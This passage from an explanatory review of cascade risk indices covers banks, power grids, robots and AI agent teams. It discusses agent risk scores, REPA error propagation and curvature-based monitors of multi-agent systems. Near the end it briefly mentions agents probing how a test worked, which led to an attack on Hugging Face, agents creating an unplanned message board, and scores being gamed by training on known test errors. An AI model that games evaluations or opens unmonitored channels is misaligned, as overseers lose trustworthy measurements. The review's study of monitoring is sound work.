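The Basel score does not model how distress spreads between banks. Borrowing $50 billion from one fragile lender adds as much to a bank's interconnectedness score as borrowing $1 billion from each of 50 strong lenders, whereas DebtRank would treat the two cases very differently. The Basel score also measures each bank relative to the others, so if every amount the indicators count doubled at every bank, no score would change, even though the banks would owe each other twice as much.

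### What weights and scaling do

Giving every category the same weight is also a choice. Suppose two systems have ratings from 0 to 1 on two indicators, where a higher rating means more risk. System A scores 0.9 and 0.2, and system B scores 0.5 on both.

| Way of combining the indicators | A | B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| Average with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
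| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |
| Higher of the two ratings | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |

A weighted average gives A the higher risk score whenever the first indicator's weight is above about 0.43. Nothing about the two systems determines whether the weight should be above or below that value.

The right way to combine indicators depends on how they produce harm. An ordinary average of two ratings can be fairly high even when one of them is low. A low rating reduces the geometric mean more, so the geometric mean suits a risk that needs both conditions, such as the risk from an agent that is easy to deceive and has dangerous permissions. If either condition could cause a disaster alone, the higher of the two ratings is a better guide.

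An analyst has to put indicators on a common scale before combining them. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises choosing a method that fits the data and the purpose of the index, and checking for extreme values first. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, so one extreme value can squeeze the others into a narrow range. Standardising by the mean and standard deviation lets extreme values influence the index more, while ranking discards the distances between systems.

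Min-max scaling can change the order of two systems even when neither has changed. Suppose a third system is added whose raw value on the first indicator is twice the previous maximum. If the minimum is still zero, A's rating on that indicator falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and B's from 0.5 to 0.25. With equal weights, A now scores 0.33 and B scores 0.38, so B ranks as the riskier system.

The handbook therefore recommends recalculating an index under other reasonable choices of indicators, scaling, weights and ways of combining them, then reporting how much the rankings change and which choice causes most of the change. For A and B, suppose any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on the first indicator is reasonable. A is riskier in 68% of that range with an ordinary average, but in only 23% with a geometric mean. The ranking depends on the method, and this should be reported along with it.

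### Agent scores based on attributes

Several groups have proposed composite scores for AI agents and robots. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, describe a "bill of materials" for an agent, which is a structured record of what it can access, remember and change. They calculate a score out of 100 from six inputs:

- how independently the agent acts
- the most dangerous tool it can use
- how sensitive its data are
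- its exposure to outside systems
- whether its memory persists
- how weak its safeguards are, for example because there is no log or emergency stop.

The average score for 13 open-source agents was 53.5. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, because it acts with little supervision, has powerful tools and can access internal data.

Dutta and Moharir also scored the agents with a second formula that used different weights. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas put only six of the 13 agents in the same risk band, out of five. A company that required special approval for agents in the top bands could therefore review different agents depending on which formula it used. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first and to notice changes, and they warn against treating it as a certificate of safety.

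The score rates one agent at a time and doesn't model how failures spread. An agent whose output feeds ten others could get the same score as an identical agent that feeds none. The record has fields for delegation and shared memory, so it could supply some of the links such a model needs.

The security organisation OWASP (2025) developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 experts, and the list includes cascading failures, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). In a separate document on AIVSS, its scoring system for agents, OWASP ranks cascading failures third among ten core risks, based on experts' judgement of severity.

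AIVSS starts from CVSS, the standard rating of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. According to the security company Spektion, the formula is

AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F* × *T*] × *M*

where *C* is the CVSS rating. *F* is the average of ten ratings of the agent's features, such as whether it can change its own code. *T* reflects how far attackers' methods have developed, and *M* is below 1 if protections are in place. In Spektion's example, a vulnerability with a rating of 6.0 sits in an agent with an *F* of 0.70. A demonstration of the attack exists, so *T* is 0.97, and partial protection makes *M* 0.83. The result is 7.2, compared with 8.7 if there were no protection.

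In this formula, the agent's features can outweigh the vulnerability. If *F* and *T* were both 1, every vulnerability would score 10 before protections, whether its CVSS rating was 2 or 9. The formula also multiplies ratings that may only indicate rank, so an agent rated 1 on some feature isn't necessarily twice as risky as one rated 0.5. OWASP includes a statistical caveat about this kind of scale.

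AIVSS can rate cascading failure as a type of threat, but it can't estimate how many agents a cascade would reach, because none of its inputs describes a particular network of agents.

### Cascades between the layers of a robot

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, do model spread, although only within a single humanoid robot. Their nodes are seven layers of the robot: physical parts, sensing, data processing, communication software, decision-making, applications, and interaction with people. The coupling strength from one layer to another is

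*D* = (0.6*S* + 0.4*E*)(1 − *M*)

where *S* is how easily a problem could spread given the design, *E* is the evidence that such problems have spread in practice, and *M* is how well existing protections block them. All three are ratings from 0 to 1.

The cascade risk of an attack that passes through layers 1, 2 and 3 is then

*D*₁₂ × *D*₂₃ × *w* × (1 − *C*₁)(1 − *C*₂)(1 − *C*₃)

Here *w* is the weight of the attack, based on its likelihood, its impact and how hard it is to detect. *C* is the share of the risk that each layer's own defences cover. As an invented example, let *S* be 0.8, *E* 0.5 and *M* 0.2 for both steps, so each *D* is 0.54. With an attack weight of 0.8 and layers whose defences cover 30%, 40% and 20% of the risk, the cascade risk is about 0.08. Analysts can use this number to rank paths, but it isn't a probability, because it is a product of judgements.

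Surve and colleagues applied the method to three robots, using public documents. They also gave each robot an overall security score, the average coverage of its defences against 39 kinds of attack, weighted by severity. Digit scored highest, at 79.5%, and Pepper lowest, at 39.9%. Yet Digit's reported cascade risk was higher, at 0.113 on the path from data processing through decision-making to applications, compared with 0.078 for Pepper on the path from sensing through data processing to decision-making. If the ratings are right, a robot can be well protected on average and still have a weak path that can't be seen from its overall score.

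The overall score probably makes all three robots look more secure than they are, because it is calculated as if defences work independently. A defence with limited effect that a manufacturer has barely implemented counts as stopping about 6% of an attack. Ten of these together count as stopping 48%, even if they all share a flaw.

The cascade analysis covers only two-step paths. Surve and colleagues report that three-step paths did not change which paths were most dangerous, and that short paths dominate the ranking. Their formula guarantees much of this, because every extra layer multiplies the result by two more numbers that are at most 1, so lengthening a path can never raise its risk. In a real robot, a longer path could do more damage because it reaches more layers.

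Their test of uncertainty also falls short of the handbook's advice. They varied the attack weights and the ratings of the defences at random by up to 25% in 1,000 runs, and Digit's overall score changed by only about three points. Independent errors largely cancel out across so many ratings, so the test does not show how much the score would change if every defence were overrated. The runs also kept the coupling strengths fixed, although these determine which paths exist.

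### An inventory that passes on failures

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine a list of attributes with a network of agents. They designed the method for financial institutions, which keep inventories of the models they use. Each agent first gets an inherent risk score:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the worst harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10, and *A* is its autonomy, from 1 to 5. *T* is the total points for its tools, with each tool given between 0.5 points, if it only reads internal data, and 5, if it takes irreversible actions such as wire transfers. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap *T* at 20, so the highest possible score is 38. A trading agent with an *I* of 10, an *A* of 5 and a *T* of 13 scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13, or 35.2.

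The cap is meant to stop a long list of harmless tools from making an agent look dangerous. An indexing program with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, in the lowest of three tiers. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim in their abstract to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but this holds only for agents with little impact or autonomy. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4 scores 24 without tools, in the middle tier. With 23 read-only internal tools it scores 28.6, just above the top tier's boundary of 28.5.

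The composite score then adds the effect of failures elsewhere:

composite risk = *R* + 15 × failed agents upstream + 5 × blocked agents upstream

An agent is upstream of another if its output reaches the other, directly or through intermediate agents. Under a separate rule, if an agent fails its test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, whatever their scores.

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated the failure of the trade-execution agent in an inventory of 17 agents with 15 links. The system blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. The table shows some of their scores, and its last column is calculated from their list of links.

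| Agent | Inherent risk | Composite risk after the failure | Agents blocked if this agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution (failed) | 35.2 | 35.2 | 6 |
| Credit decisions | 33.8 | 33.8 | 4 |
| Position limits | 20.0 | 35.0 | 3 |
| Limit-breach alerts | 16.4 | 36.4 | 1 |
| Report formatting | 4.8 | 29.8 | 0 |

The alert agent has a higher composite risk than the agent that failed, although it could pass a failure on to only one other agent. The composite score thus measures how exposed an agent is to upstream failures. The last column is more useful for deciding which agent to protect first.

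The simulation confirms that the rule works as written, but it isn't evidence about how errors spread, because Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the agents, the links and the failure. Under the rule, every link always passes the failure on. If each link did so with probability 0.3, as in the star of four agents, the trade-execution agent would cause an average of 0.9 other agents to fail instead of six.

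Blocking all six is a reasonable precaution if a corrupted trade would cost far more than a pause, but one mistaken test result would then stop seven of the 17 agents. Besides testing agents directly, the system compares their written reasoning with reasoning recorded during validation. A large change blocks the agents downstream at once, and a smaller one does so if nobody resolves it in time. In the simulation, which used artificial data, a common way of setting the threshold for a smaller change flagged about 90% of healthy top-tier agents. A threshold that accounted for the different sample sizes flagged none of the healthy agents.

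## Do the indices predict cascades?

People use cascade risk indices for several purposes, and each requires a different test. An index for deciding which nodes to protect has to give the highest scores to the nodes whose failures would do the most damage, but only the order of the scores matters. A forecast of cascade size should match records that were not used to build the index. An early warning has to leave time to act, and false alarms must be rare enough that people still respond.

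### Power grids

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether a grid's layout is enough to predict blackouts. They disabled up to ten nodes at a time in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and in a standard test grid, choosing the nodes at random or by rules such as "most links" or "most power carried". They used the layout alone to calculate the average distance between nodes and the connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. They simulated each blackout with a model that reroutes power according to approximate electrical laws and disconnects overloaded lines.

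The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48, so connectivity loss accounted for only about 23% of the variation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. The worst attack also depended on the measure. It was an attack on the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths when measured by average distance, on the nodes with the most links when measured by connectivity loss, and on the nodes that carried the most power when measured by simulated blackout size. A defender who relied on average distance or connectivity loss could therefore protect the wrong substations. But the blackouts were simulated too, so the test compares a crude model with a more realistic one.

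Simulators are hard to check against real blackouts. *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by an IEEE working group that included Bialek, Ciapessoni and Cirio, explains that an exact match is too strict a test. A tiny difference can decide whether a line trips, so even the real grid might respond differently to the same trigger on two different days. Reproducing one past blackout also proves little, because modellers usually adjust the simulator's settings until the sequence fits. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) calls it an open question whether such tuning helps in simulating other blackouts.

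Bialek and colleagues suggest comparing statistics instead, such as the distribution of blackout sizes. This can rule out a simulator whose statistics are far off, but it can't prove that a simulator is right. *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021) simulated 1,200 double outages on a small test grid and compared the results with those of several other simulators. The simulators gave similar probabilities for small blackouts but diverged for medium and large ones, where accuracy matters most.

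*Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, 2019) compared a simulator called OPA with records from the western North American grid. On each simulated day, OPA disables lines at random. It then reroutes the power and gives each overloaded line a fixed probability of failing, repeating these two steps until no more lines fail. Simulated demand grows by about 2% a year, and lines involved in a blackout get higher limits afterwards, because engineers would upgrade them.

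OPA's simulated blackout sizes matched the records well on maps of 1,553 and 2,504 nodes, but the comparison failed "fairly badly" on a more detailed, 19,402-node map of the same grid. The detailed map had many more branching lines at its edges, where one outage cuts off everyone downstream. Carreras and colleagues restored the match by dividing the failure probability of overloaded lines in these branches by ten. They give a physical reason for a lower value, but they chose the value to fit the same records they used to judge the result. The test therefore shows that OPA can describe past blackouts. Testing its forecasts would require setting the parameters on the early years of the record and predicting the later ones.

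Another approach replaces the map of the grid with an influence graph, which shows how likely each outage is to follow another. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei built one from simulated cascades in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015). Its distribution of cascade sizes nearly matched the simulator's. Zhou, Dobson and colleagues built theirs from a utility's real outages in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (2019). It reproduced the recorded cascade sizes and identified the lines most involved in large cascades. Zhou and colleagues calculate that upgrading these lines would make large cascades rarer, but only later outage records could confirm this.

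Training on simulated cascades can distort a forecast even if the simulator is sound. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) uses 30,000 simulated cascades for each of two test grids to predict whether a cascade will be small, medium, large or very large. On the smaller grid, 44% of the simulated cascades are large or very large. In the ten-year utility record that Dobson and Carreras analysed, at least 78% of cascades ended after their first stage. A model trained on the simulated mix would probably predict too many large cascades on a real grid unless someone corrected for the difference.

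### Banks

Financial crises from long before the indices existed offer a stronger test. Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2020), in *Back to the future*, collected share prices and balance sheets for New York banks before 1933 and calculated CoVaR and SRISK around eight panics. Both indices helped identify the systemically important banks up to six months before a panic, even after accounting for standard risk measures, but totals for the whole banking system were "only somewhat effective" at predicting crises. These banks had no federal deposit insurance, so the result may not apply to modern banks.

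*Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy* (Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt, 2015) tested whether 19 measures of systemic risk could predict economic downturns in the United States and Europe. In an early draft, Giglio, Kelly and colleagues (2013) found that individual measures predicted little. Indices that combined them did provide significant information about the worst outcomes in periods not used for fitting. A downturn can happen without a cascade among banks, so this is only indirect evidence about cascades.

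*Dynamic CoVaR Modeling* (Dimitriadis and Hoga, 2022) reports better CoVaR forecasts for large US banks than those of existing models. But the forecasts are hard to check because so few days are relevant. Ten years contain only about 125 trading days in a bank's worst 5%, and the system's loss should exceed a correct 5% CoVaR on about six of them. If losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, a standard test would still miss the error about 40% of the time. *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) argues for formal tests of these forecasts, which can at least show how strong the evidence is.

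#### When the loans are hidden

DebtRank and clearing models need to know who lent to whom, but analysts often have only each bank's totals. Suppose banks A and B have each borrowed $60 million, and banks C and D have each lent $60 million. C may have lent only to A, and D only to B. Or each lender may have split its money equally between the two borrowers. Both networks fit the same totals, but they give different results if A fails and repays nothing:

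| Capital of each lender | C lent only to A | Both lenders split their money |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | C fails | Neither lender fails |
| $25 million | C fails | Both lenders fail |

If the lenders had concentrated their loans, assuming an even split would understate contagion in the first row and overstate it in the second. No fixed correction can remove both errors. An analyst can instead calculate the index for many networks that fit the totals, as Bardoscia and colleagues did with 100, and report the range as well as the average.

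### Measuring how agents respond to errors

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested predictions for language-model agents on questions they had not used for fitting. Their method, REPA, measures how each agent responds to errors and combines these responses into a prediction for the whole team. Xie and colleagues' fits, by contrast, started from the adoption a team had already shown after one round.

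The researchers run a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed, for four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. The researchers use these scores to estimate how changes in earlier agents' outputs affect an agent's input, and how changes in that input affect its output.

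Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent's output changes by half as much as its input, and that 80% of this change reaches the next agent. If a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.6, its output changes by 0.3. The second agent's input then changes by 0.24 and its output by 0.12. REPA makes this calculation along every route to the final answer and adds the results:

predicted change = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ)*MBz*

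Here *z* is the measured change from the planted error, *B* describes how it enters the agents' inputs, and *M* describes how the agents respond. *W* carries a change from one agent's output to the next's, *L* is the number of links in the longest route, and *C* selects the final answer. The formula is a version of the path sum that worked for the ten-program chain. REPA treats each round of a discussion as a new set of nodes, so the network has no loops and the sum always ends.

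Yu and colleagues tested teams built on three Qwen models, with six workflows including chains, debates and voting. They compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted error without using the workflow. Rank correlation measures how well a method orders the test conditions, where 1 is a perfect order.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
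|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA was much better at ordering the conditions but barely better at predicting the size of the change.

The same contrast appeared in a wider benchmark of ten settings: seven subjects, such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, and three sets of questions that require several facts. Each setting had 100 questions for fitting, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, while the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. On photosynthesis, REPA ordered the conditions well (correlation 0.82), but its predictions were off by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator could use REPA to find the more vulnerable arrangement, but not to set a limit on damage.

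The outcome scores are also a problem because the observer had information about the planted error when it scored the runs for the main predictions, although it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence. A later check of observers used a different scoring procedure, so it doesn't validate these scores. The direct regression used the same scores, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the absolute figures. The scores also measure changes in the final text, which don't necessarily mean a wrong answer or a failed task.

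#### Finding and repairing the faulty agent

Yu and colleagues also used a related calculation to find a disabled agent. It succeeded 77% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43% and 23% for a method that looked only at local changes. The test was fairly easy because they always disabled the first agent, which then gave an obvious placeholder instead of an answer. A plausible false claim would be harder to trace. In a separate repair test, restoring one agent's instructions raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of healthy teams.

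Their experiments also show that an index of spread from one agent would miss the harm from an error that reaches all agents at once. When a factual error reached only one agent, average accuracy across the six workflows fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When the same error reached all agents through their shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

### Warnings and staged tests

REPA needs a planted error to measure, but an operator also wants to notice trouble that nobody planted. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, looks for warnings in the shape of the message network. It uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbours of the two agents that a link joins. The curvature is high if the neighbours overlap, which gives messages other routes, and negative if the link is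 a bottleneck. In the simplest version, every link in a fully connected group of four agents has a curvature of 2/3, while a single link between two fully connected groups of three has −2/3.

The method learns how curvature and message content normally change together, then flags departures from this pattern as warnings. In the experiments, unusual curvature appeared several turns before any message openly broke the rules. Fast agents may complete several turns in seconds, so the response to a warning might have to be automatic.

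False alarms could still make such a detector impractical. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a cascade, and a detector catches 95% of cascades but flags 5% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 95 cascades and raise 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Slowing the agents down might be an acceptable response to such an alarm, but shutting the system down would not.

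In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to situations where failures could do more harm. It also recommends combining simulations with observations of real use, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which people attack their own system to find weaknesses. The combined evidence is more convincing than any one kind because each has different flaws.

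The report also covers whether a test is valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results and agrees with real outcomes. A simulation can give the same cascade size every time and still be wrong if its agents are more careful than the deployed ones. Even if 300 independent pilot tasks produce no cascade, the true rate could be about 1%, or about 100 cascades a day at 10,000 tasks a day.

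### Small errors near the threshold

Size forecasts are least reliable when the reproduction number, *m*, is close to 1. Raising *m* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the mean cascade size, and large cascades become more common still, as these figures for a Poisson branching process show:

| Reproduction number | Mean cascade size | Chance of at least 100 failures | Chance of at least 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
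| 0.90 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4.1% | 0.15% |

Cascades of at least 1,000 failures become about 150 times as likely, although *m* has risen by less than 6%. Estimating *m* to within ±0.025 with 95% confidence requires around 5,700 recorded failures. With fewer, reporting a range of cascade sizes is better than giving a single forecast. An error that shifts every node's estimate in the same direction may leave the nodes' ranking unchanged, which could partly explain why indices often rank nodes better than they forecast cascades.

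### Obstacles and partial remedies

Large cascades are too rare to test most indices by counting them. Bialek and colleagues put very large North American blackouts at about 13 a year, but these are spread across many grids. Suppose one grid has a large blackout every ten years on average, and its index falls by half after an upgrade. Even if the risk has also halved, it would take about 200 years of records to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Small cascades provide evidence much sooner, as in Ren and Dobson's estimates of *m*. Simulations can add more cases, but what they can show depends on which cases are included. *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025) leaves out cascades that stop at the initial failures, so its data can't show how often a trigger spreads at all.

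Links can also be missing from the records or appear during the cascade, like the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. REPA uses the connections that each run actually made, which is better than using the planned layout, but Yu and colleagues tested only fixed workflows. In a changing system, operators could rebuild the network from message logs at short intervals and recalculate the index. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) points out that a grid also changes over 14 years, so statistics from a record that long describe the average risk over the period rather than the current risk.

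People and agents also adapt. If operators act on a warning and prevent a cascade, the warning may look like a false alarm, so they should record what they did. Changes in behaviour can also break the statistical relations behind an index. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) introduces a way to detect such breaks for CoVaR, which earlier methods could not do. For AI agents, operators should repeat their tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

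An attacker can choose triggers that do more damage than random failures. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, ten random node failures caused an average blackout of 20%, but disabling the ten nodes that carried the most power caused one of 72%. An index should therefore report the worst trigger the analyst found as well as the average. That trigger still gives only a lower limit on the danger, because a grid of 1,000 nodes has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, too many to test. Red teaming can find attacks the model leaves out, but it can't prove that no worse attack exists.

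A score can become less meaningful when there is a reward for improving it. Banks can shrink their balance sheets at year-end to lower their Basel scores, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of agents' attempts to learn how a test worked. A company that must keep its agents below a risk limit could train them on the known test errors without making them better at handling new ones. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some test errors secret, replacing them regularly and measuring at unannounced times. They should also compare the scores with losses in real use, because a score that keeps improving while losses stay the same has probably stopped measuring the risk.
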